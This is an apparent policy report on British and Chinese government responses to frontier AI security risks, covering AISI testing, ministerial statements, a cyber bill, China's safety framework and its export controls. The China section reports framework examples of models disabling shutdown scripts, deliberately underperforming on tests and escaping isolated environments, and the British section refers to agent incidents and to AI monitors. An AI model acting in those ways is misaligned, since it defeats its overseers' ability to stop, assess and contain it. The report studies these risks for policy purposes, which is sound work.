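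Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". This was partly a change of emphasis, since the institute's staff had already been testing whether AI models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and they continued to do so. But ministers also said that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and they added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. In the same week they declined to sign the Paris AI summit's communiqué, which dealt mostly with inclusion and sustainability.

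The institute kept two teams working on loss of control after it changed its name. One designs ways to stop a model from undermining its operators, for example by having people audit whatever an AI monitor flags as suspicious. The other funds research into training models to do what people intend, preferably by methods that need little human supervision.

By October 2025 the intelligence agencies had publicly raised the same concern. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned in his annual threat update about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He called this a potential future risk and said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but he thought it would be reckless to ignore the possibility of harm. His update meets the first sign of recognition, and it covers a risk to which the American agencies gave only a few lines.

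### How the institute gets and tests models

AISI can test any model that the public can buy or download, but it needs the developer's agreement to test others. Developers often give its staff access to a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off so that testers can see what it can do without them. The testers ask the model sets of technical questions, try to get past its safeguards, and set it long tasks in simulated computer networks such as Zero Energy. They report their findings to ministers, to agencies such as the NCSC, and to the developer, which decides how to respond and can fix weaknesses before release.

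The institute has no power to block a release or punish a developer that stops sending it models. If its staff found that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, they could warn the company, brief ministers and publish a report, but they could not legally delay the launch. Companies cooperate partly because the institute is useful to them. It had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, and few outside laboratories can match that. The institute also has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, which it presents as deepening an existing partnership. Such memoranda do not normally create legal duties.

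Like the American procedure of June 2026, the British system relies on consent. The NSA's tests are classified, but AISI publishes many of its findings, including unflattering ones about named models. Other governments and the public can use these findings, and publishing them puts some pressure on developers.

British access to new models may also depend on the US government. Ministers announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributed this to work with leading developers "and the US Government". AISI would not obviously need to consult another government before testing a private company's product, so presumably the American procedure for models with dangerous cyber abilities has given US officials some say in who sees them early.

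AISI's legal position is also unsettled. Ministers said in January 2025 that they intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, but in mid-2026 it still described itself as a research organisation within a government department. A future minister could therefore shrink or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

### Yvette Cooper's nuclear comparison

The Foreign Office used the strongest public language. On July 6, 2026, Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, published the essay *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026) through the think tank Chatham House. It grouped technological change with geopolitical instability, economic coercion and climate damage as parts of one growing threat. Cooper went further in advance extracts published in The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026), saying that AI may become the "greatest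 security challenge of the next decade".

Cooper based her argument on a comparison with nuclear weapons. She wrote that governments agreed on nuclear controls only after Hiroshima had shown them what the technology could do, and that they should not wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima", a phrase highlighted in The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. She was mostly concerned about misuse. Turner's *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks* lists the dangers she had in mind as destabilising democracies, automating cyberattacks and helping to develop biological or chemical weapons.

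The comparison is less encouraging than Cooper made it sound. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima, so even a visible catastrophe did not produce quick agreement. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large plants, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model. In the essay, Cooper urged other governments to join Britain in writing international rules, but it created no programme or legal power at home. Cooper has since left the post. Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by September, kept the diplomatic ambition and gave AI a larger place in government. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in January, now attends cabinet as minister for AI.

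### The statement of September 7

Narayan's written statement to Parliament after the summer's agent incidents is the fullest official account of how Britain sees the danger. Narayan began with capability, citing AISI tests published in May in which the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is a little more than fivefold growth per year, and the newest models were well above that trend.

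On loss of control, Narayan wrote that if capabilities advance faster than the techniques for securing, controlling or directing AI systems, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". McCallum had spoken eleven months earlier of a risk for the years ahead, but Narayan was describing models that had already operated without controls robust enough to contain them. AISI responded to its own incident by restricting its test systems' internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time and strengthening the isolated environments in which agents run.

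Narayan ranked the dangers more bluntly three weeks later, when a reporter at the Labour Party conference asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning of human extinction. Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that the minister put cyberattacks first, then the spread of tools that raise biological and chemical risks, and then models that go beyond their instructions. He took the extinction warning seriously but thought it depended on a long chain of reasoning. The government has spent its money in roughly the order he ranked the dangers.

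The statement lists three sums:

| Sum | Purpose | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| £115 million | Two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents | Yes |
| £210 million | The Government Cyber Action Plan, to improve the security and resilience of public services | No |
| £90 million over three years | Cyber resilience across the wider economy | No |

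Only £115 million of the £415 million total, about 28 per cent, is specifically for AI risks. The £210 million was public eight months earlier, when Narayan (2026), in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, described it as money for the government's cyber resilience in general. Listing the three sums together makes the response to the summer's incidents look larger than it was. General cyber spending would have been sensible even without frontier models, but it still helps against AI risks, since a hospital that patches its systems promptly is harder for a criminal or a runaway agent to break into.

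The £115 million comes from the Defence Investment Plan, so ministers have classed AI biosecurity and agent incidents as defence matters. It also pays for work on biological misuse, which neither American document of June 2026 publicly assigned to an agency. The statement does not split the sum between the two programmes or give AISI's own budget.

Most of the rest is guidance. The NCSC published advice in August on deploying AI agents securely, and it is leading a longer project called Cyber Shield, in which government and industry will use AI for defence on a national scale. Narayan also told MPs that ministers would consider covering autonomous systems more clearly in the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use to judge how well essential services protect themselves.

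### The measures of October 12

Five weeks later Narayan announced further steps in a speech at Imperial College London and another written statement. In the speech, Narayan compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures were at very different stages, and only one involved work that had already produced results.

In two pilots, officials used frontier AI to strengthen the government's own cyber defences. This helped staff identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, and the government plans to extend the pilots. The number is hard to interpret because a potential vulnerability may be anything from a serious hole to a setting that nobody could exploit, and the summary at the top of the Cabinet Office's announcement drops the word "potential". Interpreting it also requires knowing how many ordinary scanning software would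 have found. Still, the pilots show the government using the same AI abilities that worry it, and few other states have reported doing so inside their own networks.

Extending the programme will also give AI systems more access to government computers, which can create what Peter Wallich, who used to work at AISI, calls "AI safety debt". GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* explains the term as the gap between the safety measures a system has and the ones it needs. Wallich argues that small gaps look harmless individually but can add up to a gradual loss of visibility and control.

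As a second measure, the NCSC and AISI are working out how the state should respond when AI agents cause a serious incident. The reasoning is that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Part of the £115 million will pay for this capability. Britain is therefore further along than the United States on the fifth sign, an incident plan, though officials were still designing theirs in October. The government had earlier commissioned the research organisation RAND to study loss-of-control emergencies. RAND's July 2025 report recommended a shared definition of such an event, criteria for detecting one, and agreed steps for escalating and containing it. It also recommended that governments consider requiring companies to report.

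In the October announcement, the government takes up the reporting idea cautiously. It will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines and regulators have long used such reports because near misses are much more common than crashes and reveal the same faults. Most of the summer's agent incidents were arguably near misses, and the public knows about them because the organisations involved chose to disclose them. A duty to report would remove that choice, but ministers have so far promised only to examine the idea with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to report.

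Two other items are less developed. Ministers want to support AI verification, which means checking a company's claims about how it built and tested a system, and have promised details in the coming months. They also referred to a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce that leads the wider work. The Cabinet Office links the taskforce to growth and better public services as well as resilience, so its existence is weak evidence of a security policy.

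Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This message shows the limits of British power, because a minister with authority over releases would have issued an order or set a standard.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government's main legislation in this area began as an ordinary cyber security law. It updates 2018 regulations that cover essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some digital service providers. The government told Parliament that those regulations were out of date, according to Hansard, the official record of debates.

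The bill would require organisations within its scope to send an initial notice within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that the NCSC would receive these notices alongside the regulators, and that the duty would cover serious breaches that had not yet interrupted a service. Data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems would also have to warn customers probably harmed by an incident.

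None of this regulates the training or release of AI models, but the government would learn quickly when an AI-assisted attack or a misbehaving agent had compromised a hospital. In October, ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill and the rules around it to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities against emerging AI dangers, including loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Few governments have connected loss of control to specific public services.

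A week later, on October 19, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much larger power. According to Smith, an energy company or data centre's reliance on an AI model could bring the model's developer into the bill's scope as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused.

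The two accounts are compatible if the clause is a broad enabling power that lets ministers set the duties later. Telecompaper's account would fit narrow regulations, and Smith's would fit ambitious ones. Smith's complaint about procedure is fair, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments and left Parliament little time to examine it. Even ambitious regulations would reach a developer through its customers in essential services, so they would be poorly suited to a model that endangered the public but that no power station or hospital used.

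Other parliamentarians wanted emergency shutdown powers. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a clause covering cases where an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a security failure in an essential network, whether or not the AI had acted autonomously. By early June, the Commons had not considered the amendment. Peers pressed for similar powers in September, and Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that month that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Restricting access within Britain is more realistic than shutting a model down, since most of the relevant data centres are abroad.

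The bill has moved slowly. It was introduced on November 12, 2025, had its third reading in the Commons on June 16, 2026, and began its committee stage in the Lords on September 1, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on December 7. It was therefore not law in early December, and the AI provisions would need further regulations even after it passed.

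Some critics want the bill to be tougher on cyber security in general. On November 16 the Lords' National Resilience Committee said the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks from Russia, China and Iran. The bill had been in development for more than five years, and the committee still found its security standards inadequate (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). That is slow compared with AI, whose cyber abilities double every five months.

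### The missing law for frontier developers

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, reaffirmed the plan that July. Ministers delayed it several times. In March 2025 they promised a consultation in due course. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that they had dropped plans for a short AI bill in favour of a broader one in the next session of Parliament. By December Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, was telling MPs that she preferred acting in specific areas to writing one all-encompassing bill.

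Several groups are still pressing the government to act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, wants compulsory testing before deployment and powers for regulators to intervene when a model poses serious risks. ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, wants a ban on developing superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the Lords, was leading ControlAI's effort to have the government formally recognise AI as a national and global security threat. Formal recognition would change much less than compulsory testing, because after McCallum's speech and Narayan's September statement it would mostly confirm what officials already say in public.

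The government argues that expertise has to come before law. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that early laws to protect children in mills and factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate, with just four inspectors, in 1833. The argument has some merit. A licensing law does little if the regulator cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and thanks to AISI Britain could probably enforce such a law better than most countries. But the history also supports the government's critics, because the 1833 inspectors had an Act of Parliament that let them enter a mill and enforce rules on its owner, while AISI has the expertise but can examine a model only if the developer invites it to.

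Narayan seems to accept part of the criticism. In September he called testing "good but clearly insufficient", and in October he told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products.

Opponents of regulation argue that it delays the release of AI models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, relative to the United States. If frontier models are also the best tools for finding software flaws, a delay leaves defenders worse equipped. However, Britain had no AI law, so the delays there must have come from other rules or from companies' commercial choices. The figure therefore does not show what such a law would do, and a testing requirement that applied only to a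 few of the most capable models might add little delay.

### Reliance on American companies

Britain has no general-purpose frontier model, and Smith describes it as dependent on access to American and Chinese ones. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that critics welcomed the peers' proposal for emergency powers but argued that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A British minister with the power to switch off a dangerous American model still could not keep a useful one running if its developer or the American president withdrew it.

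Ministers have acknowledged the problem, including Kendall (2026) in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, an April 2026 speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The technology department's account of the speech, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (DSIT, 2026), links that control and leverage to national security. Kendall cited British founders and investors, AISI, and Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs domestic AI firms. Britain cannot expect to match American spending on frontier models, but the word "leverage" suggests it can try to be good enough at something, such as security testing, that American companies and officials would rather not lose its help.

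The government has resisted writing that aim into law. On June 16, during the bill's Commons stages, MPs rejected a clause that would have required a published strategy on digital sovereignty, covering foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology. The vote was 255 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a proposal in the same debate for a review of suppliers that foreign states own or control. Such a review would cover Chinese state enterprises but not the private American companies on which Britain depends most for AI.

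For now ministers rely on good relations. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, asked AI companies to join the government in a "generational endeavour" on cyber defence (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). Burnham told the United Nations in September that frontier laboratories were a "multiplier of risk" and offered Britain as an honest broker between competing national interests. He has made AI a central subject of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, for which AISI is to help shape technical standards. Acting as a broker will be difficult because the White House has reportedly told G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Britain is also poorly placed to press Washington hard, since its own testing programme needs American companies' consent.

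### Readiness for a serious incident

In December 2026 the debate turned to what Burnham's government could practically do. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects the coming year to be hugely important for AI regulation and reports that the prime minister wants Britain to take the lead. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how well the British state works, focuses on preparation inside government in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. That focus is useful because the debate is mostly about new laws, and a statute would not decide who answers the telephone when an AI agent gets into a hospital network at night, or whether that person knows whom to call at the developer.

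The government has responded with the October programme, and ministers and their critics largely agree on this subject. Narayan said in the Imperial College speech that a major cyberattack on Britain, similar to a recent breach of Australian health systems, was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). They differ mainly over whether the preparations match that forecast. Funding for an incident response capability dates only from the autumn, and officials were still working out how the response should run.

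## China

Chinese officials, unlike their American and British counterparts, can keep an AI service from the public until its developer passes a security review. Chinese official documents also describe loss of control over AI in more detail than anything the White House has published. But the reviews mainly cover forbidden speech, and the documents on loss of control are guidance that no company has to follow. Observers disagree about how seriously China takes frontier AI largely because they weigh these facts differently.

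### The holistic concept of national security

Xi Jinping, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, introduced a "holistic" concept of national security in April 2014. Under it, the party treats threats to food supplies, finance, culture, the environment and the armed forces as parts of a single problem. The official list of security fields began with 11 and has grown to about 20, including AI. Political security, which in party usage means the survival of party rule and the socialist system, ranks above the rest.

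The first sign of recognition, a security document that names AI as a danger, is therefore weaker evidence in China than elsewhere. China's list of national security concerns already includes grain and the deep sea, so adding AI does not set it apart from ordinary politics, as it would if a British minister called AI a national security risk. The danger a Chinese official has in mind may also be either a runaway AI agent or a rumour about the leadership.

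The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies), so translators have to choose between the two English words each time. *Anquan* appears in the Chinese names of both the Ministry of State Security and the AI Safety Governance Framework. A reader who knows only the English titles can easily mistake a censorship rule for a rule about dangerous models.

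Chinese policy also pairs security with development. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the pairing to a 2014 statement in which Xi made each a condition of the other. It also notes that China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis" on both. Webster believes the government knows that the two can conflict but insists on both anyway.

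### AI in the party's plans and in law

The Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI on April 25, 2025, its first since 2018. Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), devotes one of its six paragraphs on Xi's speech to risk. In that paragraph, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of the rest is about his goals for China to gain superiority in AI, master high-end chips and basic software, and build a hardware and software system under its own control.

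Xi's speech thus dealt far more with rivalry and dependence than with misuse or loss of control. But the race he described was not mainly to build artificial general intelligence. An expert writing in Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* on the session pointed out that the government had concentrated on spreading AI through the economy and widening access to computing power, and had not put its key resources behind a few chosen companies.

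Before Xi asked for an emergency response, China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, already named AI among the risks that authorities should prepare for, along with epidemics and cyberattacks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes two kinds of disaster that such planning would have to cover: an AI model giving malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, and an AI system evading its creators, acquiring resources and copying itself. By late 2025 Chinese standards bodies were also working on an emergency response standard for AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and favours international cooperation. This put China at roughly the stage Britain reached in October 2026, with AI on the official list of risks and the response procedure still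 in preparation.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, added its first clause on AI. The clause commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, to improve ethical rules, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Regulators can cite it when they write more detailed rules, but it puts no specific duty on developers, so a company could not breach it by training a dangerous model.

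The 2026–2030 five-year plan also starts from the holistic concept. The party's proposal for the plan, adopted in October 2025, lists AI among the emerging fields in which the state must build up its security capacity. According to *网络安全 2026* (2026), a Chinese cybersecurity industry report, the proposal's security passages mainly concern preventing risks and making the economy and society more resilient. The report also notes that the proposal presents AI as a means of improving security, and chips and basic software as core technologies for China to master. Because the proposal treats AI as both a danger and a tool, it is weaker evidence of concern about frontier models than the length of its security chapter might suggest.

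### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's fullest official treatment of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. It comes from TC260, a technical standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260 published the first version in 2024 and version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reproduces the official announcement of version 2.0 in English.

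Version 2.0 of the framework added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang listed humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework protects, after national security and social stability. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes growing official concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

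Version 3.0, published on September 14, 2026, is much more concrete. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) observes that AI has begun to improve itself and that its pace and direction might outrun human foresight and control. The section on model risks describes systems that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box of examples covers three kinds of incident:

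- models that received a shutdown command and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task;
- models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done;
- models that broke out of an isolated environment and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores.

The third kind closely resembles the incidents that American developers and the British institute disclosed in the summer. Chinese officials were evidently following those disclosures and worked them into national guidance within weeks.

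The framework also covers misuse and dependence. It warns that AI lets people launch complex cyberattacks with plain-language instructions, and that defences based on fixed rules may fail. It says users can strip the safeguards from open-source models, and that nobody can then repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot audit their safety rules. On supply chains, it accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, of using export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services.

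All of this is advice, and the framework also states that promoting AI innovation is the "first priority", wording that would also fit an American executive order. Companies can adopt its more practical parts, such as the principles for grading risks and an appendix on managing AI agents, and later standards can include them.

Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which a major standards body identified 11 threats from AI agents and proposed eight new standards. Concordia AI sees this as a move from occasional warnings about particular products to systematic rules. So far, though, the binding rules for interactive AI have concerned companionship. Regulations on humanlike chatbots that took effect in July 2026 ban virtual partners for minors.

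### Registration, testing and content rules

China's binding control over models began with the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, which White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* identifies as the country's first administrative regulation specifically on generative AI services. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its model with the authorities before launch. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

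A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out how companies should meet these requirements. In force since November 1, 2025, it contains basic safety requirements for generative AI services, including checks on training data and tests of model output. Its first category of risk is content that violates core socialist values. A developer preparing for registration therefore spends much of its effort making sure its chatbot refuses, or answers acceptably, when a user asks about Taiwan or the party's history.

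This procedure is a form of compulsory testing before release, and it meets the fourth sign of recognition, legal power over developers, more clearly than anything in Washington or London. But the tests are poorly suited to the risks of frontier models, because a chatbot could pass every political test question and still be able to break into a hospital network. The measures also apply only to services for the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. A rule of this kind would not have covered the summer's testing incidents.

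China's regulator already receives models before launch and can refuse to register them, so it could add tests for cyber or biological abilities without new legislation. In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks from AI, which suggests some interest in doing so.

China has no single equivalent of the British AI Security Institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, it is presented abroad as China's counterpart to such institutes. The association is a network of existing bodies, not a state laboratory with its own testers. Much of the expertise is in places such as the Shanghai laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT),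 a state think tank. Foreign institutes now have somebody to talk to, but it is unclear who in the Chinese state would examine a model that might be as capable as Mythos.

### Mythos and the Ministry of State Security

China had spent a year promoting cheap, open AI to the world, but by the summer its officials were worried about Mythos, a closed American model they could not obtain. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported in August that they privately feared the United States could turn it into an offensive cyber weapon.

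On June 12 the US Commerce Department placed two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, under export controls that covered every foreign country and every foreigner in the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide while it discussed how to restore access. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) calls the episode an escalation of American "securitization" and notes that the NSA reportedly kept using the earlier Mythos Preview. From Beijing, it looked as if the United States was withholding dangerous AI from the world while its own signals intelligence agency kept using it.

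Chinese companies responded with their own products. On June 24 the cybersecurity firm 360 Security Technology announced what it called a domestic answer to Mythos, and argued that China could not do without such a capability (AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). As a security company, 360 has an obvious interest in making that argument, and its claim to match Mythos would need support from a test like the British one.

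China's most senior public warning about AI came on September 13, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article in the internet regulator's journal. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence and secret police agency. Chen cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI has become much better at finding software flaws and writing malware. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, notes that he gave no example of an attack. His concern is similar to that of the Five Eyes agencies.

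Chen's order of priorities was different from theirs, however. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, summarises the six risks in the article:

- threats to political, institutional and ideological security, for example when "hostile forces" use AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply;
- the upgrade in cyberattack and defence that the two American models represent;
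- espionage and data leaks;
- American technology controls and alleged monopolies;
- the use of algorithms in governing society;
- the effect of AI on military operations.

Politics comes first, as the holistic concept requires. In Martin's summary, none of the six dangers is an AI system that escapes its operators. TC260 made loss of control a core risk in a framework it published the next day. The internet regulator's experts and the security ministry therefore appear to stress different dangers, or at least to address different audiences. Chen also left out China's own offensive operations. Earlier that year, Martin's publication reported on leaked documents that appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

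### Open weights and the October export rules

Mythos also made China's own models a security problem for Beijing. The best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in cyber ability, and criminals inside China could download them too. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change, as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported the same week that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to advanced models.

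On October 16, the commerce and science ministries responded by proposing to add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only under licence. The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), puts 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15. Effective immediately and until the new list comes into force, anyone exporting these technologies must first register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

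Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, give the commerce ministry's reasoning and its answers on how the rules would work:

| Activity | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Exporting AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code | Banned |
| Exporting AI technology that helps find software flaws | Restricted, so it needs a licence |
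| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs a licence, with automatic approval in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic approval, almost as soon as the company applies |
| Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or online connection | Outside the rules |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the rules |

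The ministry justified the controls partly by citing the dangers of frontier AI. Its spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, military industry and government systems, and said one aim was to keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting malware technology fits this explanation well, and would be one of the few binding rules anywhere aimed at a specific dangerous AI capability.

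A company in China may need a full licence to install a model for one known customer abroad, but it gets permission almost automatically to publish the same model for everyone. If the main worry were terrorists, publication would be more alarming than the private transfer. The rules make more sense as industrial and foreign policy, since open models win China users and influence, while a private transfer may give a competitor something valuable.

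Approval is automatic but still required, and the ministry could make it less automatic later. Catherine Thorbecke argued in the Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so. Six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration mostly showed companies how the new process works.

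Some developers have also grown more careful. Concordia AI's headlines for September and October mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on the cyberattack abilities of Moonshot's Kimi model, and a new safety department at ByteDance. These steps may reflect pressure from regulators, commercial caution or real concern, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

### Computing power and American chips

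China's fear of dependence is well founded, because American export controls limit the advanced chips its developers can buy. In the April 2025 speech, Xi acknowledged that China was behind in some respects and told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", Xinhua reported.

That belief affects how the government sees the other risks. A government that thinks it is behind has less reason to slow its own developers, and it may suspect that a rival is proposing joint restraint to keep it behind.

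The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips they could legally get. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export controls. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. By September the regulator had reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

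The 2026 framework gives two justifications for these limits: foreign chips may contain hidden flaws that let somebody alter a model or steal its weights, and a supplier who can cut China off is a danger even if its products are sound. The limits also guarantee customers for Huawei. They make advanced chips scarcer in the short run, which suggests that the leadership takes dependence seriously enough to accept that scarcity in order to reduce it.

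### Talks with Washington and the campaign for global rules

The two governments have talked about AI despite their rivalry. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though little followed. In the autumn of 2025 Xi told Donald Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" on AI. They then had a specific topic to discuss in Mythos, a model that ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 had suddenly put AI safety back on the agenda.

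Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, and the two sides launched a dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was more doubtful. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, he accepted that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both countries and that they would need to cooperate in the long term, but he saw little willingness in China to make and keep strong safety commitments. Xi and Trump held another summit in the autumn, and in mid-October Concordia AI was still asking what would come next. The talks have not yet produced a binding limit on what either country's developers may build.

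China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, announced in July 2025, calls for shared infrastructure, open cooperation, common standards and joint work on safety, and emphasizes the needs of developing countries. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report, uses the plan as the starting point for its survey of governance since then. In July 2026, governments signed the agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, according to *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese engineering centre. The conference where they signed it produced another plan for cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and safety.

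China's commerce ministry promised easier terms for exports of technology that members of the new organisation need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. Members may therefore get Chinese technology along with safety cooperation, much as American partners get better access to models and chips by accepting American conditions.

### How seriously Beijing takes extreme risks

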